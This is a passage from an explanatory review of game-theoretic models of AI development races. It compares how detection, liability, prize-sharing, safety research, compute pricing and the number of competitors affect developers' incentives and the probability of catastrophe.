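In one of their examples, the firms are already past the danger point and racing brings disaster after one year on average, if the model's unit of time is a year. Endless racing is sustainable only if detection takes more than 15 years on average. The threshold is this long because a safe future is worth about eight and a half times as much to a firm as racing on, so stopping is worthwhile even with a one-in-sixteen chance that the rival notices before disaster strikes. If the difference between those payoffs were smaller,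 detection would have to be much faster to make stopping worthwhile.

Faster detection can also do harm. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm suspects its rival might never stop. With the same numbers, let each firm think there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If detection takes somewhat more than 2.3 years on average, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes less, the agreement fails, because the wait for proof that the other has stopped is short enough that each firm would rather keep going until it has that proof. Stopping first is worthwhile only when detection takes less than about seven months, and at delays between these two thresholds every equilibrium ends in disaster.

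Firms in this model cannot restart once they stop, which makes a stop unusually convincing. A real AI company could pause and resume in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, where firms can change speed at any time, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

So the advice to keep rivals ignorant, which follows from the 2013 model, could undermine the agreements that would end the race. Ideally, developers would be able to verify each other's restraint without learning exactly how close they are. That may be difficult, since an inspector checking whether a company has stopped training more capable systems will probably learn a lot about how capable its systems are.

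In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a different bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their dynamic model, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. This bargain can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for leading are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the capability gap lies within a certain range.

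## What losing and disaster cost each competitor

Inspections and bargains can help only developers who would rather stop together than race. That preference depends largely on what a developer gets if it loses and how much its own racing adds to a risk everyone shares.

### From prisoner's dilemma to waiting

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes a post by Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but in Ash's view, if superintelligent AI is as dangerous as its critics fear, building it amounts to using it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that fear of disaster can deter a country only if the country thinks the probability of disaster is well above 50 percent.

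The essay replies with a small model in which winning with a safe AI is worth 1, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −1, and the outcome is worth 0 if nobody builds. A developer whose rival waits should also wait once the probability of disaster passes a threshold, which is 50 percent only if a disaster is exactly as bad as a win is good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

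The table below shows A's payoffs when a disaster is worth −9. In the essay's model, only the first AI counts, so a second racer adds no risk. In the table, a second racer raises the risk of disaster by half, for example from 10 percent to 15 percent. If both race and avoid disaster, each is equally likely to win.

| | 5% risk from one racer | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both wait** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
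| **A races, B waits** | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| **A waits, B races** | −1.40 | −2.20 | −3.00 |
| **Both race** | −0.68 | −2.03 | −3.38 |
| **Type of game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Waiting is always better |

At 5 percent, A does better by racing whatever B does, though both would prefer that neither raced. At 15 percent, A's best response is to do whatever B does, so mutual waiting and mutual racing are both equilibria. This is a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. At 25 percent, A should wait even if B races. The first case gives way to the second at 10 percent, and the second to the third at about 18 percent.

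According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10 percent or more. That would place them at or beyond the first change if they also consider a disaster nine times as bad as a win is good, but they may not weigh the two that way. A reader of the essay points out that somebody in power might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, which would make winning worth far more and raise the threshold.

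The second change depends on how much risk a second racer adds. If the second racer adds a fraction f of the first racer's risk, racing against a rival that also races is worthwhile only while the risk from one racer is below 1/(1 + 9f). When f = 0, as in the essay's model, this threshold is 100 percent, so the coordination game lasts until disaster is certain. When f = 1, the threshold is 10 percent, and the prisoner's dilemma turns directly into a game where waiting is always better.

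In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) finds a similar split in a game about letting AI systems design their own successors. A player who does this gains 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players. If the two players' risks add up, r = 3/4 produces a prisoner's dilemma, and r = 3/2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other player does. If the risks do not add up, r = 3/2 produces a coordination game.

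Conitzer compares this last case to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn the whole house down, so a tenant whose neighbour lights candles might as well light some too. Both tenants lighting candles is an equilibrium, but it seems a strange one to end up in. Conitzer's best explanation is that the tenants are in the habit of lighting tiny candles, and each still expects the other to light one when only large ones are available.

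The right value of f for AI depends on why systems fail. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI pursue its developers' goals, the first such system will probably cause the disaster, and a second will add little risk. If failures come from each developer's own mistakes, every additional project is another chance for a mistake. Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these extremes. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative existential risks to a model of competition between the United States and China, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

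### What losing costs

In the essay's model, the payoff from losing doesn't affect whether mutual waiting is an equilibrium, because nobody loses when both wait. It does affect how much a developer has to trust its rival. Suppose the risk is 15 percent and a second racer adds nothing to it. Waiting leaves a developer 0.5 better off than racing if the rival also waits, but 0.85 worse off if the rival races. So it should wait only if it thinks the rival is at least 63 percent likely to wait too. If losing were worth 0 instead of −1, 46 percent would be enough. If losing is still worth −1 but a second racer raises the risk by half, as in the table, the required chance falls to 26 percent.

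Researchers disagree about how bad losing would be. Abraham and colleagues give the second country a positive payoff, because it can adopt the AI that the first has built. At the other extreme, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that it also makes racing extremely dangerous. A race, they say, would increase the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, with the same structure as the coordination game above. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also doubts that going fast is clearly good, even for a selfish developer.

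### A leader that can afford to wait

Roussel and colleagues define pausing as putting safety first, which does not rule out building superintelligence. If both states pause, one still wins the race safely and the other loses. The payoff from losing therefore helps determine whether a mutual pause is stable.

The two states can also differ in capability. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2 on a scale where racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability, and the technology is fairly predictable. If both pause, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time. Racing while the laggard pauses would raise this to 97 percent, which is too small a gain to justify a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The laggard has more to gain, because racing while the frontrunner pauses would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

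Their formulas give four kinds of outcome, depending on the cost of a catastrophe, C, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. These are the values of C that produce each when the winner takes everything:

| Frontrunner's lead | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| **0.1** | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
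| **0.2** | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When C is 5, evenly matched states could end up either racing or pausing, but both pause if one leads by 0.1 or 0.2. When C is 2, a mutual pause is stable between evenly matched states, but a state that is 0.2 behind will race while the frontrunner pauses. The risk of catastrophe when only the trailing state races is 5.7 percent.

The thresholds fall when winning matters less or the technology is less predictable. For equally capable states, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 cuts the lower threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the higher one from 8.9 to 5.9. If the measure of uncertainty doubles instead, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

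A state in this model may pause even when its rival races, because it can still win by luck and only the winner's care affects the risk of catastrophe. If the two are evenly matched, pausing against a racing rival lowers that risk only from 15 to about 12.3 percent, while the state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 percent. The state therefore won't pause until C reaches 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for a moratorium look limited, but argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. This is evidence of growing concern, but it does not show that any government puts C above the relevant threshold.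 Tan notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning about existential risk.

### When the shared loss cancels out

In Tan's model, two players race to deploy an AI worth V. The first to deploy becomes the leader and pays a cost, I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the follower receives a share S of its value. Otherwise each player suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are:

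Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 200 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is better than following once the AI's value, V, exceeds 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If V is 50, a player can expect −10 from deploying and −40 from letting its rival deploy. Doubling D lowers these payoffs to −50 and −80. The difference is still 30, so deploying is still better, but the suicide region now extends up to 112.5. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms race at a negative expected value, in their case as the market grows.

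If neither player deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −10, but Tan's race is already under way and neither player expects the other to hold back. In the essay's model, D likewise cancels out of a developer's choice once its rival is racing.

How soon the rival would deploy also matters. Tan assumes that the probability of a safe AI rises with the time spent on safety research, so the losses cancel exactly only if both players would deploy at the same moment. Suppose the probability has reached 80 percent after five years and would reach about 85.5 percent by the time the rival deploys, a year from now. With V = 50, a player would prefer to let the rival go first if D exceeded about 545. If the rival were only a month from deploying, D would have to exceed about 5,700. The size of the disaster can therefore deter a player, but hardly at all when its rival is about to deploy.

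Tan accepts that a leader can put safety first if monitoring shows that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. But a laggard could also learn from monitoring that its rival is almost ready, and might then deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Leopold Aschenbrenner raised a similar objection to treaties in a 2024 passage that the essay quotes, arguing that "breakout" is too easy and too tempting.

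A larger potential disaster can speed up the race when developers believe their own AI is safer than their rivals'. In the example with D = 200, suppose a developer thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Letting the rival go first now has an expected payoff of −60, so the advantage of deploying rises from 30 to 50. Doubling D would raise it to 70. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. Rivals can all believe that their own AI is the safer one, although they cannot all be right. By the same formula, a developer that thought its rival was safer would be more willing to wait.

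Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race. In the model, such an accident raises the players' estimates of D, but D cancels out. However, the players could also learn from an accident that their systems are less likely to be safe. If π fell from 80 to 40 percent, V would have to reach 25 instead of 12.5 before leading was better than following. Each player might also conclude from an accident that the other was ready to stop, which could be enough to make both stop in a coordination game. Tan allows that an accident could help by leading governments to change the payoffs, either by making the deployer liable or by making the winner share the prize.

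### Making the first deployer pay

Liability that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. In the example with D = 200, suppose a leader whose AI is unsafe must pay 50 on top of its own loss. Leading is then better than following only when V exceeds 25, twice the original threshold.

A planner who cared about both players would deploy only when V exceeded 112.5, because their combined loss from a disaster is 400. Tan shows that a liability of 2D, here also 400, would make the leader wait for the same value. The leader's own loss from a disaster has already cancelled out, so the liability must equal both players' losses combined.

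No developer could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up capital in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. This penalty deters uncertified deployment more than a liability of the same size in Tan's formula, because a developer pays the liability only if its AI is unsafe. In the example, a certain forfeit of 80 would deter as much as a liability of 400 with a one-in-five chance of having to pay it.

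Even so, Tan acknowledges that a developer might consider the forfeit worth accepting to dominate its rivals. The penalty also needs an authority that can impose it on every competitor. A government could penalize companies in its own country, but no regulator has such power over both the United States and China, the two rivals Tan mainly has in mind.

### Sharing the prize

Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first. In Tan's model, leading has no advantage if the follower gets half the value, and in the example a follower's share of 44 percent is enough to eliminate the suicide region. In practice, how much sharing can help depends on how much the prize, rather than the shared hazard, drives the race. Gan estimates this split by calibration.

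In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the precipice model. It lowers the competitors' effective enmity if the loser benefits from the donation as much as the winner does, because the two then compete only for what the winner keeps. The loser does not need to receive any of the money.

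If a company pledges a share p of the prize, and g measures how far it values the donation below its own profits, effective enmity becomes

e × (1 − p)/(1 − pg)

A company with g = 0 values the donation as much as keeping the money, while one with g = 1 values it no more than a disaster. At g = 0.5, pledging two thirds of the prize halves enmity.

Take two companies that know each other's capabilities, with a capability spread, mu, of 0.4. As long as mu is below e, the average risk of disaster is

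1 − mu/(e(n + 1))

With enmity e = 1, the risk is 1 − 0.4/3, or 87 percent. Halving e to 0.5 reduces it to 1 − 0.4/1.5, or 73 percent. The clause doubles the average safety level, but only from 13 to 27 percent. Enmity would have to fall to 0.1 to bring the risk down to about 23 percent, and at g = 0.5 that would take a pledge of about 95 percent.

The companies gain from these pledges even though they give up much of the prize. Without a clause, each has an expected payoff of 0.067 in this race because disaster is very likely. A two-thirds pledge raises it to 0.133, and pledging everything raises it to 0.5 by removing the risk. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. In this example, they would benefit from pledging everything even if they valued a donated dollar at only 7 percent of a dollar of profit.

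A company that discovered it was ahead could still be better off keeping the clause, depending on the size of its lead. With a capability gap of 0.2, e = 1 and no clause, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2. Its expected payoff would be 0.2 and its rival's would be zero. At g = 0.5, an 89 percent pledge would allow the leader to choose full safety without being overtaken, raising its expected payoff to 0.56 and its rival's to 0.44. A leader far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway would be better off without the clause, but leaving would add no risk.

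In Bova and colleagues' model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. This also lets any one company block it. Enforcing it may be harder still, because a company that had built transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. The model also assumes the winner can divide the prize, which is more realistic for a company's profits than for a state's military superiority.

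## What added safety research achieves in a race

Safety research lowers the chance that a system built at a given speed causes a disaster, whereas sharing the prize or making the first deployer pay changes what competitors stand to gain. But a competitor that held back because of the danger then has less reason to, and if it speeds up, it cancels part of the reduction in risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, which introduces software for exploring a race model, compares this effect, called risk compensation, to that of seat belts and bicycle helmets, which make people somewhat more careless but usually still leave them safer. Competition makes the effect stronger, because a company that takes more risk can also get ahead of its rivals.

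Stafford and colleagues point out that risk compensation differs from moral hazard. Moral hazard arises when somebody else will bear the harm, whereas risk compensation can arise even if everyone bears the same harm as before, because the same action has become less likely to cause it.

### Risk compensation in the precipice model

In the precipice model, competitors can respond to safety research by cutting their own safety so much that disaster becomes more likely. Suppose research reduces the risk by 20 percent at every safety level, so that a winner with safety level s causes a disaster with probability 0.8(1 − s). A team that cuts its safety by ε still raises its chance of winning by ε/mu, but the expected loss from the cut falls from ε/n to 0.8ε/n. Teams therefore keep cutting until winning is no longer valuable enough to justify further cuts. At that point, the winner's AI works with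 probability 0.8mu/(en), down from mu/(en) without the research.

These are the results for three teams with mu = 1:

| Danger removed by research | Safety level at e = 1 | Risk of disaster at e = 1 | Safety level at e = 0.5 | Risk of disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.33 | 67% | 0.67 | 33% |
| **20%** | 0.08 | 73% | 0.42 | 47% |
| **40%** | 0 | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| **60%** | 0 | 40% | 0 | 40% |
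| **80%** | 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% |

Once the teams have no precautions left to drop, they can no longer offset the benefit of further research. Research has to remove a third of the danger at e = 1, and two thirds at e = 0.5, before the race is as safe as it was at the start. The share is larger at e = 0.5 because the less hostile teams had more precautions to give up.

Modeling Cooperation uses the term "performance boundary" for the point at which going faster becomes prohibitively costly. Companies that ignore safety already operate at this boundary, so any safety improvement helps. If companies are somewhat careful, a small improvement may achieve little, and only a large one is sure to help. The group considers it highly unlikely that an improvement would raise total risk in practice. In its model, this happens only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular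 formula determines who wins. The example above assumes the first condition. Real safety techniques may work well on today's systems but poorly on much stronger ones, which would give competitors less reason to speed up.

### A technology too dangerous to use

Competitors can also respond to danger by waiting. In the preliminary draft of November 2022 by Stafford and colleagues, two states decide each period whether to deploy a technology or learn more about it first. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which limits how powerful a version it can deploy. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more dangerous, except at level 3, where a state can deploy without risk. If nobody wins or causes a disaster, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period. A win is worth 0, a loss −e and a disaster −1.

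In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at knowledge level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. A state that deploys a version one level below its knowledge level runs a 5 percent risk of disaster. The table varies the risk of deploying the most powerful version available and gives the total risk over the race under their rules. Where the game has several equilibria, they use the one with the lowest risk.

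| Risk of deploying the most powerful version | What the states do | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **22%** | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| **18%** | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both deploy the most powerful | 9% |
| **16%** | Both deploy the most powerful version they have | 17% |
| **10%** | The same | 11% |
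| **6%** | The same | 6% |

Research that cut the risk of a single deployment from 22 to 16 percent would more than quadruple the total risk. Even at 6 percent, the total risk would be higher than at 22 percent, when the technology was too risky to use. At 22 percent, the leader can wait because it expects the laggard to be cautious too if it catches up.

A safety improvement is certain to reduce the total risk only if both states would already deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Hostile states start doing so while the technology is still quite dangerous, so safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk when states are hostile. Lower enmity never raises the total risk in this model, but research must then improve safety by more before it lowers that risk.

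Risk jumps suddenly partly because the model has only three knowledge levels, and a finer scale would presumably smooth the jumps. The rise and fall in risk is more robust. Stafford and colleagues also find it with more than two states, with disasters that mainly harm the state responsible, and without a perfectly safe top level.

Knowledge can also make a laggard less dangerous. A state at level 1 runs the full risk when it deploys a level-1 version, while a state at level 2 can deploy something equally powerful more safely. If enmity is high and the level-1 version has a good chance of working, the laggard deploys it despite the risk, so catching up makes the race safer. If enmity is moderate, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous because both states may then deploy.

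Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have avoided fielding for fear of civilian deaths and accidental escalation. Partial safety advances could persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to field, even though large risks remained. Researchers might therefore wait to share their results until they can substantially reduce the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. This advice makes sense only where fear of an accident holds competitors back. If they would deploy anyway, withholding safety research just leaves the technology more dangerous.

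### Cheaper computing power

Making computing power cheaper may not make a disaster less likely, because developers can use it to improve performance as well as to do safety research. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, they have a reason to improve performance, since a developer's chance of winning is its share of all the developers' combined performance. Safety research raises the odds that a developer avoids a disaster, but better performance may make a system harder to keep safe.

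Whether cheaper computing makes developers safer depends on θ, the strength of that last effect. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power a developer puts into them. Doubling the computing power for both then multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 to the power 0.5 − 0.5θ. If the odds start at 4 to 1, they improve to about 4.8 to 1 at θ = 0.5, stay the same at θ = 1, and worsen to about 2.8 to 1 at θ = 2. More generally, if computing power raises safety with elasticity α and performance with elasticity β, cheaper computing makes identical developers safer only when θ is below α/β.

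Nobody knows the value of θ for very advanced systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpfulness and harmlessness in language models improved similarly as the models grew. This is mildly encouraging, but harmlessness in a chatbot is very different from control over a system that could cause a catastrophe.

The subsidies in this model are discounts on computing power, which a developer can use for performance as well as safety. A large enough discount for one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use the discounted computing power for safety. This result assumes a fixed prize. A developer that valued better performance for its own sake might use the computing power for that instead.

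Smaller discounts can do harm. In one example, one developer is twice as productive as the other at performance work, and a discount halves the price of computing. When θ is high, giving no discount is safest, and giving one to the stronger developer is safer than giving it to the weaker one. When θ is only moderately high, it is best to give the discount to the stronger developer, because this eases the pressure on the likely winner.

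Giving the more cautious developer a discount can also backfire. Its rival may cut corners to keep up, whereas the cautious developer would give up less safety if the rival received the discount. A discount for the cautious developer is reliably better than one for its rival only if the rival believes safety is very easy to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, and have not proved that they hold in general. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen concludes that changing prices is not especially promising and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

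### The value of a month

A developer in Jensen and colleagues' model invests in safety only once. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, so the speed of the race determines how much has accumulated when each new system arrives.

Three labs go through a takeoff period that begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between research and customers. At full speed, it uses 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and help from AI systems makes capability research ten times as productive by the end of the period. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the labs make half of their progress in the last three.

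The hazard comes partly from using existing systems and partly from training stronger ones whose properties are still unknown. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share multiplies the hazard from every later system by about 0.36. Slower capability research therefore gives labs more safety knowledge by the time they build each new system, but it also exposes them for longer to the hazard from the systems they already have.

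Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At racing speed, the extra knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by 10.8 percent a month and the longer exposure raises it by 2.6 percent, so V is about 8.3 percent after rounding. If every lab took a month longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. Without any safety learning, V would be negative at every speed, and even labs that cared about the whole industry's risk would have no reason to slow down.

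Suppose the three labs are level and one considers arriving a month later. Its own systems account for a third of the total hazard, so the delay reduces the total by about 2.8 percent. But the lab also receives its payoff a month later, which lowers its value by 0.25 percent at the discount rate r, and becomes less likely to win the prize. Gan uses κ for the importance of a head start and sets it at 0.075 a month. At that value, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, and a month's delay lowers a level lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize makes up half of everything the labs stand to gain, a share written as π, so the lower chance of winning reduces the lab's expected payoff by 2.5 percent.

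The costs add up to 2.75 percent, which just about equals what the lab gains from the delay. Multiplying both sides by the number of labs gives the condition for a racing equilibrium:

**V = nr + κ(n − 1)π**

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. The 0.25 is the discount rate, r. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, which triples the weight on r and adds the 0.50. The 7.5 comes from the incentive to win the prize. The total rises with the number of labs.

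A common rule slows every lab at once, so none falls behind the others. One of them still wins the prize, and the labs get the full benefit of the reduction in hazard. The only drawback is that a later prize is discounted, so the best common rule for the labs keeps slowing them until V has fallen to 0.25 percent.

| | Share of computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
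|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Racing, but arriving early does not help win the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

After 69 months of doubling, each lab has nearly 3,000 times the computing power it started with, so a research share of 0.06 percent still allows a good deal of research. The low risk therefore depends on governments and companies keeping to the rule for more than five years while breaking it becomes easier and easier. With a delay of only a year, the chance of catastrophe is still nearly one in two.

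An actual rule might limit when companies can use a new model for AI research, rather than set research shares. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, among other options, making them wait perhaps nine months after the model finishes training. This would slow the cycle in which each system speeds up work on the next.

The prize and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other. If each lab counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, it would put 3.1 percent of its computing power into research and the risk would be 33 percent. Removing the prize's reward for speed closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if this change comes first, but only 39 percent if the labs already count their full hazard. Gan averages the results from the two orders to get 65 percent.

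### More safety work without a limit on speed

Gan next raises every lab's safety share and lets the labs choose their research shares again:

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| **10%** | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| **25%** | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Racing with five times as much computing power for safety is still more than nine times as dangerous as following a common rule without the increase. If the labs kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk would be about 46 percent under Gan's formulas. Instead, they speed up by moving computing power from customers to research until customers have none left.

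The improvement is also modest because of an assumption about how safety research works. At the 5 percent share, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power labs devote to safety. Using five times as much therefore speeds up learning by only about 62 percent. If safety research responded more strongly to computing power, the same increase would achieve more.

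The labs also speed up if safety research becomes more productive at the same cost. A 25 percent improvement would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their speed unchanged, but they raise their research share to 61 percent and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. When safety research becomes twice as productive, the labs' research share reaches its upper limit of 95 percent, and the risk is 44 percent instead of the roughly 32 percent it would be at an unchanged speed.

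The labs keep most of the benefit of added safety research, whereas the teams in the precipice model could lose all of it. Better safety research leaves less danger for another month of delay to remove, but it also makes each month of delay more productive. At racing speed these effects nearly cancel, so the value of another month of delay falls only slightly. Gan therefore expects safety audits, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, to lower the risk without slowing the race.

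### One lab's restraint and shared findings

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule for all three labs would. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve at the same share. If one lab cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls only to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three did so.

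The rivals slow down because each now has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, and so has more to lose from a disaster. If the prize were smaller, a slight slowdown by one lab would lead its rivals to speed up. A voluntary promise by all three labs to follow the common rule would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

Open source could slow the labs without any limit on research. In Gan's ideal version, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all three build on the same work and finish at the same time. Because no lab can get ahead, the prize no longer rewards speed. Each lab's research also makes every lab's systems more dangerous, so a lab can no longer ignore two thirds of the hazard it creates. The condition becomes V = r, as under a common rule.

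This requires complete and immediate publication. A delay before release gives the publishing lab a head start, and private research gives it a reason to speed up again. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the findings without publishing their own. Withholding the findings from them would require limiting access, which is hard to reconcile with open source. The result is more useful for identifying what drives the race than as advice to publish everything, particularly as the model omits outsiders who might misuse the findings. Monitoring how much computing power a lab uses for safety would not have the same effect as publication, because the lab's discoveries would stay private.

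### What Gan assumes

Gan bases the productivity of safety research on the same AI Futures Project example as the 18 months and the 75 percent. In that example, a system of government risk limits cuts the probability to about 40 percent. Gan also assumes that this reduction is the effect of a 12-month pause.

Gan also infers the pull of the prize, by assuming that racing labs put half their computing power into research and choosing κ so that they do. Discounting and the uncounted hazard explain only 0.75 percentage points of the required 8.3 percent a month, and Gan attributes the rest to the prize. But labs might race for other reasons, such as believing that the danger is much smaller than 75 percent. The calculation would then count the effect of that belief as part of the prize's pull.

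In Gan's model, labs get no payoff from computing power used for customers, so a lab free to choose would move all of it into safety. Gan therefore fixes safety effort, which means the model can show how labs respond to a given amount of safety work, but not whether competition would lead them to do too little. The model also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

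Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The value of a month at racing speed falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, and a much weaker prize can explain the same speed. A one-year head start would multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the main case.

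The prize also explains less of the gap. Removing its reward for speed closes 69 percent of the gap when done first, and the average over the two orders falls to 44 percent, so the hazard that labs ignore explains more than half. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. Below about 11.8 percent, the model cannot explain the assumed racing speed, because labs would choose to go even faster with no prize at all. Gan argues that the probability during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

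## The number of competitors

Gan's main calculation has three labs and gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The probability falls to 53 percent with two labs and rises to 81 percent with four. In most race models, though not all, extra competitors add danger. The effect depends largely on whether a newcomer brings its own resources or takes a share of what the industry already has, and on how much risk it adds by itself.

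### More teams in the precipice model

In the 2013 model, a newcomer brings its own capability, drawn from the same range as everybody else's. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams raise the risk when teams know everyone's capability. They also raise it when teams know nothing, unless mu is so large that even the bigger field chooses full safety. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. Their formulas give these risks at e = 0.5:

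| What the teams know | Two teams, mu = 1 | Five teams, mu = 1 | Two teams, mu = 6 | Five teams, mu = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| **Their own capability** | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

When teams know nothing about capabilities, adding competitors makes them less careful because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by risking a disaster if it wins. When they know every team's capability, they become less careful because a larger field leaves the leader with a smaller lead. The average gap between the top two teams is mu/(n + 1), which is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five.

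When teams know only their own capability, adding competitors has two opposing effects on safety. A team of any given capability takes less care when it has more rivals. At e = 0.5, it sets its safety level to its capability divided by 1.5 if there are two teams, and divided by 3 if there are five. But the winner of a five-team race tends to be more capable than the winner of a two-team race, and more capable teams take more care. At mu = 1, the first effect is larger, and the winner's average safety level falls from 0.44 with two teams to 0.28 with five.

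At mu = 6, many teams are capable enough to choose full safety, so a disaster is possible only if every team falls below the threshold for doing so. With two teams, the threshold is 1.5, and both fall below it one time in 16. With five teams, the threshold is 3, but all five fall below it only one time in 32. The most capable of those five is also likely to be proportionally closer to the threshold, so its risk averages one in six, compared with one in three for the more capable of two. Multiplying the chance that every team falls below the threshold by the average risk gives the table's figures of 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

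The five-team race becomes safer only when mu exceeds about 3.8, where both races carry a risk of about 5 percent. So in this example, more competitors help only when the risk is already low. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would rarely be useful, and that it would work only if the separated teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other's capabilities.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

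Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm spends its share on speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, or on safety, which lowers the risk of doom. In this model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

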